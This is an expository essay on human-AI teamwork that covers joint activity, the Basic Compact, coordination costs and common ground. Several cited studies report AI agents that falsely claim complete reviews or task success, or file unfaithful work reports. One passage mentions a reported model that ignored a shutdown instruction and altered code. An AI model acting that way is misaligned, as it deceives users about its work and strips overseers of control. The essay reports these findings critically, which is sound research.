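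Another option is to divide the task in advance, giving some parts to the person and others to the AI, but experimenters did this in only three of the 106 experiments. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

AI systems have changed a good deal since 2024, so the results might have changed too. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect, which could have been the start of an improvement. The same group's automated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), makes that look unlikely. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that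 pairs have got worse.

The two counts matter as much as the averages because they show that fewer than one comparison in ten included the AI by itself. A hospital can learn from the others that its doctors do better with the program, which is worth knowing, but not whether the program would have done better still without the doctors.

In both meta-analyses, picking the better of two measured scores raises the standard of comparison slightly, because the higher score is sometimes due to luck. The 2024 selection also left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, where one would expect joint work to matter most.

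Writing and other open-ended tasks may also differ from decisions. In the 2024 data, pairs showed a loss on decisions (g = −0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), although the gain could have been chance. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* gives a clear example of a gain. Thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life treatment in intensive care. The estimated share that scored 4 or more was 85 per cent for AI drafts revised by a physician, 65 per cent for texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent for texts by the AI alone. A reviser can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones, which a person filtering a diagnosis can't do.

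### Should the person go?

If a machine alone outperforms a person and machine together, the obvious response is to remove the person. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports a small example with five clinical cases. Physicians alone scored 28.97 on average, physicians with AI 33.62, and the AI alone 33.80. The test detected no benefit from adding physicians to the AI, and their time is expensive. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes more generally that, on decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, adding a human has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

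One response is to ask instead whether physicians with AI outperform physicians working alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* holds that this is the relevant question for clinical practice, and it may be the right one for a hospital whose regulator requires human oversight. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a study that never tests the AI alone can't show a reason to remove the physician.

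The objection is sometimes correct, since a machine alone can outperform the person and machine together. Woods more or less conceded this in advance. He held that the whole should perform better than either element could alone, and a pair that does worse than its own machine fails that standard. He also accepted full automation as a viable solution when the problem was a dangerous environment. The argument for judging the whole still holds, because the only way to learn that a machine outperforms the pair is to test the pair. A joint evaluation ought to include a design without the person among those it compares.

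Two serious reasons to hesitate remain. The first is that the test cases may not resemble the work. Every machine handles only a certain range of cases well, and a test of ordinary cases is little evidence of how it handles the rest. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, credit automation with an overall gain in reliability and safety. But they say it also brought a new class of failures, and that the risk of rare events with several interacting causes is particularly hard to assess.

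Whether this justifies keeping the person depends on how common unusual cases are and how much harm mistakes on them do. For example, suppose a machine alone gets 95 per cent of ordinary cases right and 20 per cent of unusual ones, while the pair gets 90 per cent and 60 per cent. The pair makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than one case in nine is unusual. If a mistake on an unusual case does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the pair is the better choice once more than about one case in eighty is unusual. A defender of the pair should be able to give rough estimates of both the frequency and the harm.

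The weak point is the 60 per cent, because that figure depends on the person doing better than the machine on cases the machine handles badly, and people may not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2021 on three tasks, with cases unlike those the AI had learned from. The pairs of person and AI still didn't outperform the AI alone. A person who looks only when alerted will never see a case that the machine wrongly classifies as normal. People who rarely make decisions unaided will also be out of practice when they need to. The captain of Flight 006 was in the cockpit to handle situations that the autopilot couldn't, and he still took over late. The possibility of unusual cases is therefore a reason to keep a person who is prepared for them, rather than just to have someone present.

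The other reason is that somebody has to answer for a wrong diagnosis, and a program can't be sued or struck off. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the pair with the person alone is useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

But a legal requirement for a human decision maker doesn't make the decisions better, and the double bind makes this reason weaker than it appears. If a radiologist has a few seconds to approve each of the program's readings and gets into trouble for slowing things down, she is responsible without much authority. Patients gain little from her signature except someone to blame. Responsibility does require that some person or organisation can decide how the machine is used and stop using it. But that could be the hospital that bought the program and sets the pace of work, so responsibility alone isn't a reason to put a person behind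 every decision.

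## Joint activity and the Basic Compact

A pair's results depend heavily on how its members work together, but the phrase "working together" can be vague. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives a more exact account. It applies Herbert Clark's analysis of how two people manage a conversation to relay races, road traffic and football teams, then describes what the analysis implies for automation.

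They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent, so that what each does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms aren't playing a duet, because neither can respond when the other slows down. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel. If one changes her argument after reading the other's results, and he then reruns an analysis to answer her, they are writing the paper jointly. The two papers might look much the same, so a reader may not be able to tell from the finished paper how the researchers worked.

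Klein and his co-authors say that people may intend to work together because their boss has put them on the same assignment, because they need each other's skills, or because they enjoy each other's company. But they must aim to produce something that neither would produce alone. The chapter quotes Woods: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." The expert system that Woods imagined in 1985 comes close to failing this test, because it produces the whole diagnosis and leaves the user to accept or reject it.

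### What the parties owe each other

Two people can intend to work together, depend on each other and still make a mess of it. Klein and colleagues therefore propose that joint activity requires a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part and to do the extra work that coordination needs. Under the Compact, the parties have these duties:

- They align their goals to some degree. Usually somebody relaxes a short-term goal of their own for the sake of a longer-term one.
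- They watch for faulty assumptions about what the others know or intend, and repair them.
- They acknowledge signals. This can include showing how they understood a signal and what they are about to do in response.
- They tell the others before they drop out.

Each party also has to be reasonably predictable, and reasonably confident that the others will do their part. Dropping out is often sensible, but it causes trouble when the others believe the agreement still holds. A party that is about to fail should also warn the others. The crew of Flight 006 got no warning as the autopilot neared its limit.

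After their initial agreement, the parties have to keep giving each other evidence that they are still taking part, because circumstances change and each party sees only some of the changes. In a conversation, people do this by taking their turns, showing what they have understood and correcting misunderstandings. Someone who stops doing these things may no longer be taking part, even if they are still in the room.

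The Compact can also be stronger or weaker. Klein and colleagues give the example of international peacekeeping missions, whose members may find the Compact hard to maintain because they work far apart or come from different cultures. A weaker Compact allows less coordination, and some teams simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complicated interactions.

### A convoy of two cars

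The chapter's main illustration comes from *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991). Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he plans to follow her car until he recognises where he is. The plan can fail in several ways.

If Alice drives as she normally does, weaving through traffic and running red lights, and loses the driver following her, she has failed to align her goals with his. In a convoy, she has to slow down and skip any shortcut that is too complicated for him to follow.

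Or a friend may arrange the convoy, so that Bob never hears from Alice that she has agreed. Without that acknowledgement, he decides that she is lost when she later turns down a series of side streets, and he goes off by himself. He has failed to check a doubtful assumption and to tell Alice that he is leaving, so she circles back to look for him. Alice fails in the same two duties if Bob takes a wrong turn and she drives on without him, concluding that he must know the way by now.

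Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, add cases in which one driver privately learns that the plan is over. The leader may realise that he doesn't know where the other driver lives, and speed away. The follower may recognise his own neighbourhood and pull over to enjoy the scenery. Each has a good reason to stop, and his only fault is not telling the other driver. They also describe a convoy that fails although both drivers are considerate. Bob has engine trouble but is afraid to pull over, because Alice might take it to mean that he knows the way. The plan fails because Bob isn't confident about how Alice will behave, even though neither has yet broken a duty.

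Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment that would prevent all this. They first tried requiring both parties to hold the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. (Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on.) This definition fails because a driver who privately learns that the goal is impossible has to give it up immediately, before there is any mutual belief.

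Their solution was to ask for something weaker from each party. Call the goal *p*. Two parties are jointly committed to *p* if they mutually believe that it isn't yet true and that both want it, and if each then stays in one of three states:

1. They don't yet believe *p*, and want it to come about.
2. They believe *p* has come about, and want this to become mutual belief.
3. They believe *p* never will come about, and want that to become mutual belief.

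They may stop only once they mutually believe that *p* is achieved or impossible, or that they no longer have a reason to want it. A driver who privately discovers one of these things is no longer committed to the convoy, but is committed to telling the other driver. This duty to give notice follows from the definition. Alice can keep leading without constantly wondering whether Bob is still interested, because he will tell her if she is wasting her time.

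The proof assumes that the parties can always reach mutual belief eventually, but real parties sometimes can't. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists failures among simulated helicopter pilots that he and his colleagues had built for military training. In one, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. A duty to give notice would have prevented that. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report. The crashed scout couldn't give notice, so the others needed a way to interpret its silence. Tambe had been patching such failures one by one, but he replaced the patches with a general model of teamwork, based on joint commitment, that also had the pilots monitor how the team was doing.

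Current software agents often fail to give notice when they leave a job unfinished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents built on twelve language models a set of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's capacity. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either reported a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

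A language model judged the reports, but the files each agent had opened were counted from its recorded actions, and a file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Most of that difference presumably comes from the unread files rather than the false claim, but the claim removes the user's reason to read those files.

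Some agents also fail to signal success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments. One model reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to navigate instead. Another model failed to report success in only four episodes, so not all models fail this way often.

### Drivers and opponents

Ordinary drivers don't share a destination, and it isn't obvious that they are doing anything together. Cohen and Levesque say they aren't, and introduced the convoy to contrast it with traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but show no teamwork. But Klein and colleagues say that traffic depends on a Basic Compact that everyone will follow the rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have a good reason to break it, and can switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others to expect unusual behaviour.

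Traffic easily meets the criterion of interdependence, but whether it meets the criterion of intention depends on how that criterion is read. If joint activity requires a product that the parties couldn't achieve alone, traffic doesn't qualify, since most drivers would get home sooner on an empty road. It does qualify if drivers only have to intend to fit in with each other, and this looser reading explains why they use blinkers. Under it, drivers have few duties to each other. A driver should signal before taking an exit but needn't tell the car behind that she has arrived, whereas Bob must tell Alice when he does. Calling traffic a joint activity is reasonable as long as nobody infers the duties of a convoy from it. The looser reading also implies that parties can coordinate without any common purpose beyond avoiding collisions.

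Two people in an angry argument have opposed goals, since each wants to win. Yet each reply depends on the last one, and Klein and colleagues hold that the two are committed to a Compact for as long as they want the argument to continue. They have to take turns and sort out what each of them said. Someone who storms out gives clear notice of leaving the Compact, but someone who only pretends to listen leaves it without telling the other person.

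A harder case is a debater who sees that her opponent has misunderstood her but keeps quiet because the mistake helps her. She intends the argument to continue and her moves depend on his, so both criteria for joint activity hold, but she is breaking the duty of repair. Since the Compact can vary in strength, it seems best to call this a joint activity with a weak Compact.

Levesque and colleagues have a stricter definition, under which there is no joint commitment if either party is suspicious of the other's goals. They point out that hostile states therefore base treaties on verification. Verification may also help with machines. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines customer-service agents that reported success when the records showed otherwise. Such reports made up 44 to 52 per cent of failures where only the agent controlled the system, but 3 per cent in the one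 domain where a simulated customer could check for itself. With only one such domain, the difference could have another cause.

### Coordination cost

Coordination cost is the time and effort that parties spend on signalling, monitoring and repairing their understanding. Klein and colleagues use the relay race to explain why this cost limits teamwork. Four runners might share 400 metres, but nobody would use 24, because the handovers would take more time than the fresh runners saved.

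They list several kinds of overhead, all of which could arise in the convoy. Bob waits at the party until Alice is ready to leave, which is synchronisation overhead. The phone call in which they agree on a route is communication overhead. If Alice hears that a road is closed and turns off before she can tell Bob, the distance he drives the wrong way is redirection overhead. If they reach a dead end, working out who made the mistake is diagnosis overhead, and it takes longer with two drivers than with one.

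Cohen and Levesque describe the overhead as what parties must accept to share a load in a way that survives misunderstandings. Parties to the Compact accept some of this overhead, which lets each of them waste the others' time. Klein and colleagues estimate that a request for an e-mail receipt takes five or ten seconds from each person. A team that asked for a receipt for each of 100 messages a day would spend a total of 17 to 33 minutes on receipts. The Compact therefore also includes a tacit duty to limit the effort that coordination takes. Without it, a party could meet the duty to signal by signalling constantly, and the others would soon stop reading the signals.

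But saving effort on signals can create more work later. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied records of programmers working with agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of 435 work reports. In a separate set of cases where the user had challenged such a claim and the agent admitted the problem, dealing with it took another 4.3 user messages on average and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. The last two figures don't include the effects of claims that nobody caught.

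Tambe programmed his simulated pilots to weigh the drawbacks of sending each message against the risk of the team's coordination failing without it. Agents built on language models don't explicitly make this calculation unless someone adds it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of these agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent added one feature to its own copy of the same software, and the agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested the result. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly improve the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

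Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. Some of that gap comes from the set-up, since a single agent could see all its work but paired agents couldn't see each other's. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Edits clashed in 29.4 per cent of cases when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a little early coordination can prevent a lot of repair.

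### The ten challenges

In *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues turned this analysis into a list for designers. They offered it as a blueprint for designing and evaluating machines and as a set of cautionary tales. They thought no machine then available or in prospect could enter fully into the Compact, so the table describes how a machine should behave. Most of the examples come from the experiments above, but the one for the fifth challenge comes from *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tests whether agents report their progress when told to.

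| Challenge | What it asks of a machine | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and its role, help maintain common ground, and signal when it can't or won't continue | Sometimes met: about one in five of the incomplete reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues disclosed the gap |
| 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what the others intend and whether they are in trouble | Failed: in 42 per cent of 50 failures that Khatua and colleagues read closely, an agent carried on as if its partner weren't doing what it had announced |
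| 3. Predictability | Behave predictably, and predict the others | Failed: over 100 reviews on five tasks, Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39, admitted a gap in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36 (Smyth and colleagues) |
| 4. Directability | Let people adjust what it does as conditions change | Partly met: agents covered more of the files when Smyth and colleagues told them to delegate parts of the review, but nobody redirected them midway |
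| 5. Status and intentions | Make its state, limits and next actions obvious | Failed: in one arrangement, agents gave the required progress reports at intermediate steps only 4.2 to 38.0 per cent of the time (*The Unreliable Progress Bar*) |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Notice and understand the others' signals | Failed: one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply (Khatua and colleagues) |
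| 7. Goal negotiation | Discuss and change goals when the situation changes | Rarely met: some successful pairs proposed alternatives and settled on one before starting (Khatua and colleagues) |
| 8. Collaboration | Use planning tools that treat every plan as provisional and open to discussion | Partly met: the set-up let agents divide the two features differently, but they seldom did so (Khatua and colleagues) |
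| 9. Attention management | Direct the others to what matters without burying them in messages | Failed: agents sent repetitive status updates with little usable detail (Khatua and colleagues) |
| 10. Cost control | Help keep the cost of coordination down | Failed: agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, with no significant gain in success (Khatua and colleagues) |

Half or more of these examples come from one experiment, which used models from 2025 and had no people in the teams. Newer models may do better. A person might also have asked the unanswered question again, or noticed that the promised code was missing. The examples show that each challenge is still a real problem, but they are poor evidence of how often a person working with a current agent would run into it.

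The challenges can also conflict. Klein, Woods and their co-authors noticed that a machine that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, and the user may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Similarly, a coding agent that announced every file it opened would do well on the fifth challenge but badly on the ninth and tenth. The list doesn't rank the challenges or specify how far each must be met. A programmer watching the agent work may want hardly any announcements, while one returning after eight hours will need a careful account of what it left undone.

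## Whether a team player is a teammate

A machine could meet all ten challenges and people might still disagree about whether it belonged to the team. A machine is a team player if it behaves in ways that help people coordinate with it, but calling it a teammate is a claim about its status, that it is a member of the team just as the people are.

A machine can be a team player without being regarded as a teammate, and vice versa. Sandry's *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots* describes bomb-disposal teams that value particular robots so highly as members that they would rather repair a damaged one than replace it. Yet a person controls these robots almost all the time, so they do little coordinating themselves. The Roomba 980, a robot vacuum cleaner, shows its owner a map of where it has cleaned, estimates how long a job will take and accepts a schedule. These features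 make it a team player in a small way, but its owner can use them all without regarding it as a teammate.

### The case against teammates

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass of Stanford University challenged the idea of robot teammates in 2007. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, quotes their verdict with approval and adds objections of his own. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

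1. A teammate accepts the team's goals, puts them ahead of its own and can be held to account.
2. Machines do none of these things.
3. So machines aren't teammates, and the word misleads the people who design and use them.

The requirements about goals come from research on human teams, which Groom summarises in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008). She objects that a robot has only a few simple goals, and that a person always set them at some point. But a machine can still act on a joint goal in the way coordination requires, as Tambe's simulated pilots did. The pilots couldn't consider the mission and turn it down, but employees often have little choice about their assignments either.

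Groom imagines a robot that enters a burning building, stays there and destroys itself, to show why it matters that robots don't put the team first. She expects its human teammates to feel frustrated and even betrayed. They might not, since a rescue team may well prefer to risk a robot, and a machine with no interests of its own has nothing to give up for the team. But the robot does need to take into account harm to the team that it doesn't feel, such as the loss of their only camera halfway through a search. Engineers can limit the risks it takes without giving it a wish to survive. Groom herself accepts that a robot might successfully fake a human mental model, if whatever it uses instead does a similar job.

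Accountability is harder to imitate. Shneiderman points out that no legal system holds computers liable, and he expects this to continue. But a search dog isn't legally or morally responsible for anything, and it would be odd to deny that it works as part of the team. Accountability seems necessary only for roles where somebody must answer for a decision. That is a good reason to keep machines out of those roles, but not out of every team.

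So whether machines are teammates depends partly on how strictly one defines the word. Whether the word misleads people is a separate, empirical question. Groom and Nass thought that calling a machine a teammate leads users to expect it to behave like a person, and that they react badly when it doesn't. The bomb-disposal robots are weak evidence against this, because soldiers who steer a robot by remote control have little reason to expect it to think for itself. The prediction applies better to machines that seem more capable than they are.

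Shneiderman mainly worries that designers may copy human abilities and neglect what computers do best. He describes a rescue robot whose designers had it send text messages about what its camera was "seeing", when a photo or video would have given the operators more information in less time. This is a fair criticism of the robot, but none of the ten challenges requires a machine to communicate as a person would. A designer who followed the tenth challenge and tried to limit the effort of coordination would have sent the video.

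### Teaming as a separate ability

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that AI needs "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. They distinguish this from skill at the task itself. They think many machines are like a very capable person who is hard to work with. For example, a program might be able to send a warning but have no strategy for judging whether the user is too busy to read it.

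They don't think designers can add teaming at the end, because it may require a different kind of machine. The first Roomba moved at random and changed direction when it bumped into something. No app could have made it report which areas it had left dirty, because it had no map. The Roomba 980 builds a map and plans its route, which makes it more efficient at cleaning and easier to work with.

Johnson and Vera also claim that developers who aim for full automation always end up needing human collaboration. Their evidence for this has held up less well. They compared Google's car, designed to work without a driver, with Tesla's driver assistance, and emphasized that only Tesla had a commercial product. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since launched a commercial driverless taxi service. A machine can therefore succeed when the person is removed from the task. The taxis still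 have to coordinate with passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, so they need some teaming ability, but not the same kind as a car that shares the driving with a person.

Shneiderman would probably want much the same features in a vacuum cleaner as Johnson and Vera, but he would call it an appliance. For more advanced machines, he prefers the model of a "tele-bot", a device that a person controls, perhaps from far away, with considerable help from automation. One example is the Da Vinci surgical robot, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console. This model suits surgery better than it suits a coding agent that works for eight hours while the programmer is asleep. The agent's designer has to decide when it should stop, when it should ask and what it should report in the morning. Research on teamwork offers more help with these questions than the tele-bot model does.

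### A child, a novice and a language model

Klein, Woods and their co-authors never claimed that machines were full members of a team. In the 2004 paper that set out the ten challenges, they suggested that agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, under a restricted form of the Basic Compact. Such a member takes instructions too literally, anticipates poorly and misses nuance, and the rest of the team has to allow for this. Fifteen years later, Johnson and Vera thought that even a dog or a two-year-old was a better teammate than the most sophisticated technology in use.

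The 2004 paper also cites a more pessimistic claim by Charles Billings and Woods that people and machines are inherently unequal in their ability to coordinate, and that this asymmetry will always make mixed teams difficult to design. Johnson and Vera observe that people usually have to compensate for the asymmetry.

Language models have made some of the evidence for this claim outdated. Groom wrote in 2008 that no robot had come close to taking a full part in conversation, which she considered the basic requirement for a teammate. In 2019, Johnson and Vera could still cite a complaint that assistants such as Siri matched one output to each input instead of holding a dialogue. Current models hold long conversations, explain their work and accept corrections in ordinary language, most of which a two-year-old can't do.

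But in Groom's account, besides speaking fluently, each party has to work out what the other means and check that they agree. The agents tested by Khatua and colleagues and by Smyth and colleagues had the language they needed, but they often failed to check that they agreed about the work or to report accurately how much of it they had done.

Those experiments didn't include people working alongside the agents. People who do work with agents seem to carry much of the burden that Billings and Woods had in mind. In the cases that Yang and colleagues studied, for example, the users caught the false claims and had to pursue them. The asymmetry has therefore narrowed a good deal in language but less in reliability. Nothing so far establishes that it will last forever, since that depends on machines nobody has built yet.

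The comparison with a child is now also misleading in one respect. A child's speech gives adults a rough idea of how much the child understands, so they know when to check, but a language model's statements about what it will do are a much poorer guide to its behavior. Johnson and Vera quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people who see a machine perform a task assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same.

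### Does the word change anything?

If people treat a machine differently because somebody called it a teammate, then the choice of word is a design decision. Clifford Nass and his colleagues (1996) looked for the minimal cues that lead people to treat other humans as teammates, and designed an experiment to test whether the same cues work with a computer. They concentrated on two cues, shared identity and interdependence. A shared identity can be little more than a label. Interdependence gives people a practical reason to pay attention to the computer, so if it changed their behavior, that wouldn't show that the word "teammate" had any effect.

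People do seem to feel more loyal to a robot when it is on their team. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer robots to humans from another group. In some experiments, participants gave unpleasant noise blasts to human opponents to spare robots on their own team, although they still favoured their human teammates over the robots. In an experiment with 54 teams, getting people to identify with their robots increased their trust in the robots, and this trust was associated with better team performance. Whether more trust is good depends on how trustworthy the robot is.

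Calling a machine a teammate might also change how people disagree with it. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* that someone who thinks of a robot as an advanced tool will have technical disagreements with it about how it carries out the task, while someone who thinks of it as a humanlike teammate with a mind will take the disagreement more personally. This is plausible, but it is a theory, and testing it would mean changing what people believe about a robot while keeping its behaviour the same.

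A good test of the label would also vary the machine's conduct separately, to find out whether a flattering name can make up for poor coordination. Experimenters could adapt the design of *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, which crossed a coworker's status (subordinate, peer or supervisor) with its appearance (human, humanlike robot or machinelike robot) and measured how much people relied on the coworker and ceded responsibility to it.

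### Measuring conduct and membership separately

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that measure conduct and membership separately. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, people rate what a machine was like to work with on one task, for instance whether they felt that it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The items come from eight qualities of a good partner in joint activity, including observability, directability and knowing one's own limits. On the Teaming Perception Scale, people rate whether they felt part of a team and what they and the machine each contributed. Both use ratings from 1 to 6.

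Attig and colleagues tried the scales on 409 people in three settings:

| Participants | What they worked with | Scales used |
|---|---|---|
| 94 students | Another person and two programs, as partners in the card game Hanabi | Both |
| 182 people recruited online | Four versions of a chatbot, for checking facts in encyclopedia articles | Both |
| 133 drivers of electric cars | Tesla's planner for routes and charging stops | Cooperativity only |

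They didn't ask the drivers about teaming because they thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it. So in their view, a tool can be cooperative without being a teammate.

In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Attig and colleagues expected players to rate the human partner highest, a program with rules derived from human play second, and a program that had taught itself by reinforcement learning last, because its moves are harder to interpret. They report that both scales distinguished partners that cooperated better from those that cooperated worse, and related broadly as expected to other measures, such as perceived competence.

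The players learned whether their partner was a person or a machine after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires. A higher rating for the human than for the programs could therefore reflect better play or knowing that the partner was human. The comparison between the two programs doesn't have this problem.

Both scales also measure how cooperation feels to the person, which can differ from how well it is going. A coding agent that falsely reports a complete review may score high on communicating its status, at least until somebody checks the files.

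### Who has the last word

Gao and colleagues describe people and AI as partners of equal cognitive standing, but they reserve the final decision for people. Human teams often work this way too. An airline captain can overrule the first officer, and both belong to the crew. Johnson and Vera's account also allows for this arrangement. They want people and machines to be able to influence each other, and a machine can influence a person with a warning or suggestion that the person has the authority to ignore.

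A more serious difficulty is that Gao and colleagues want people and AI to share responsibility, dividing it at each stage of a task according to their strengths. People and AI can divide the work this way, but if a machine can't answer for anything, as Shneiderman holds, any responsibility a designer assigns to it belongs to some person or organisation, and the design should specify which. Shneiderman mentions that the US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" to make human responsibility clear.

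Gao and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 model did not follow an instruction to shut down and altered the system's code. They conclude that the traditional view of AI as a tool fails at that point. But a saw that won't switch off is still a tool. The incident is better evidence that people have final control only if engineers make the off switch work, whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate.

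The choice of word could matter most where a machine replaces a human colleague. Gao's group has worked on airliners flown by a single pilot, in which the onboard system would be a "cognitive collaborator", a ground station would share information and responsibility, and the pilot would keep final control. The first officer on Flight 006 could warn the captain, and could have taken the controls if the captain had collapsed. A regulator would need to know which of these things the onboard system can do and who is responsible when it fails, and couldn't learn either from the name "collaborator".

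## Common ground and how it breaks down

People can coordinate with a machine only if they have some idea of what it has registered about the work. Human colleagues keep track of what each other has noticed so quickly that an outsider may not follow. Klein and colleagues open their chapter on joint activity with two anaesthetists during a brain operation. The senior one comes back into the operating theatre, sees the monitors and remarks, "Nice and tachycardic" (the patient's heart is beating too fast). The junior one replies that this is "better than nice and bradycardic" (beating too slowly). After this exchange, the two could start working out what had gone wrong.

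*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. As in the convoy, "mutual" means that each party must also believe that the other knows. People add to their common ground through a process called grounding, in which a speaker presents something and the listener then has to accept it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had checked what he said.

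People never understand each other perfectly, so they aim for understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand. A nod is enough in gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time, presumably because a number with one wrong digit is useless. People ordinarily want positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", continued attention or a sensible reply. A sensible reply is especially useful because it both shows understanding and moves the conversation on. People don't need each "uh huh" confirmed in turn, because then the conversation would never end.

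The effort needed to show understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a nod takes almost no effort, and the speaker can spot a puzzled look at once. In typed conversation, acknowledging a message takes effort and may interrupt the other person, and neither person can see the other frown.

### What the anaesthetists shared

Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing common ground into three parts. Initial common ground is what the parties bring with them. Both anaesthetists knew the vocabulary and each other's roles, and both knew that in this operation a fast heart rate is safer than a slow one.

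Public events so far are what has happened in the activity up to now. The two anaesthetists' shared knowledge of these events had a gap because the senior one had used a quiet period to check on another patient. While he was away, their own patient's heart rate fell. The junior anaesthetist treated it and paged him, and the treatment raised the heart rate too far.

The monitors showed the current state of the activity, and both could see that the heart was beating too fast. In his remark, the senior anaesthetist gave his reading of the monitors and invited an explanation. He learned from the reply about the event he had missed. The reply could be so short because he already knew why a fast heartbeat was better than a slow one. A visitor who didn't know this could have seen the same monitors and heard the same words without learning much.

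The two anaesthetists didn't need to know all the same things. Klein and colleagues point out that people with different roles and training see the work differently, and that reconciling their views can improve the result. They therefore describe common ground as a process of "communicating, testing, updating, tailoring, and repairing" mutual understanding. Common ground also erodes while people build it, because each party keeps seeing different events and interpreting them differently. Teams counter this by giving reminders, updating anyone who was away, and watching for signs that somebody has lost track.

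### Three things that common ground is not

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes shared mental models as compatible knowledge that team members hold about the task and each other. Two anaesthetists who trained at the same hospital might have very similar models before they met, but they would still have no common ground about a particular patient.

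Situation awareness, as Endsley describes it, can belong to one person alone. The senior anaesthetist could have improved his by reading the patient's record without telling anyone. But the junior anaesthetist couldn't have relied on this without knowing that his colleague had read it.

A shared display doesn't guarantee common ground either, because people can't always tell what others have noticed on it. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which a large screen showed everyone the same map. A brigade commander saw an important event appear on it but couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed, so he radioed him to point it out.

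A language model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, raises the same problem. Suppose a programmer has put last month's plan into the window but has since given up on the second half, and thinks this is obvious from what she has asked for today. She and the model both have the plan, but they have no common ground about which parts still apply. *Unconfounding Common Ground* applies this distinction to experiments, where showing an effect of common ground requires researchers to keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. By that standard, if a model answers better after receiving a document, the improvement shows only that the document was useful.

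### Predicting each other

Mutual predictability is each party's ability to anticipate the others' actions well enough to plan its own. Klein and colleagues regard common ground as perhaps the most important basis for this predictability. If a senior and a junior anaesthetist both know that the junior will page when something goes wrong, the senior can leave the room and treat the absence of a page as a sign that all is well.

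People also predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other's place. This often fails with machines, so users have to rely more on how a machine has behaved before. That is why a machine that adapts to its user can become harder to predict. For example, a coding agent might ask permission before it edits a test, then stop asking after the programmer has approved twenty such edits. It now fits her habits better, but she has learned to assume that the tests are unchanged unless it asks, and that assumption is now wrong.

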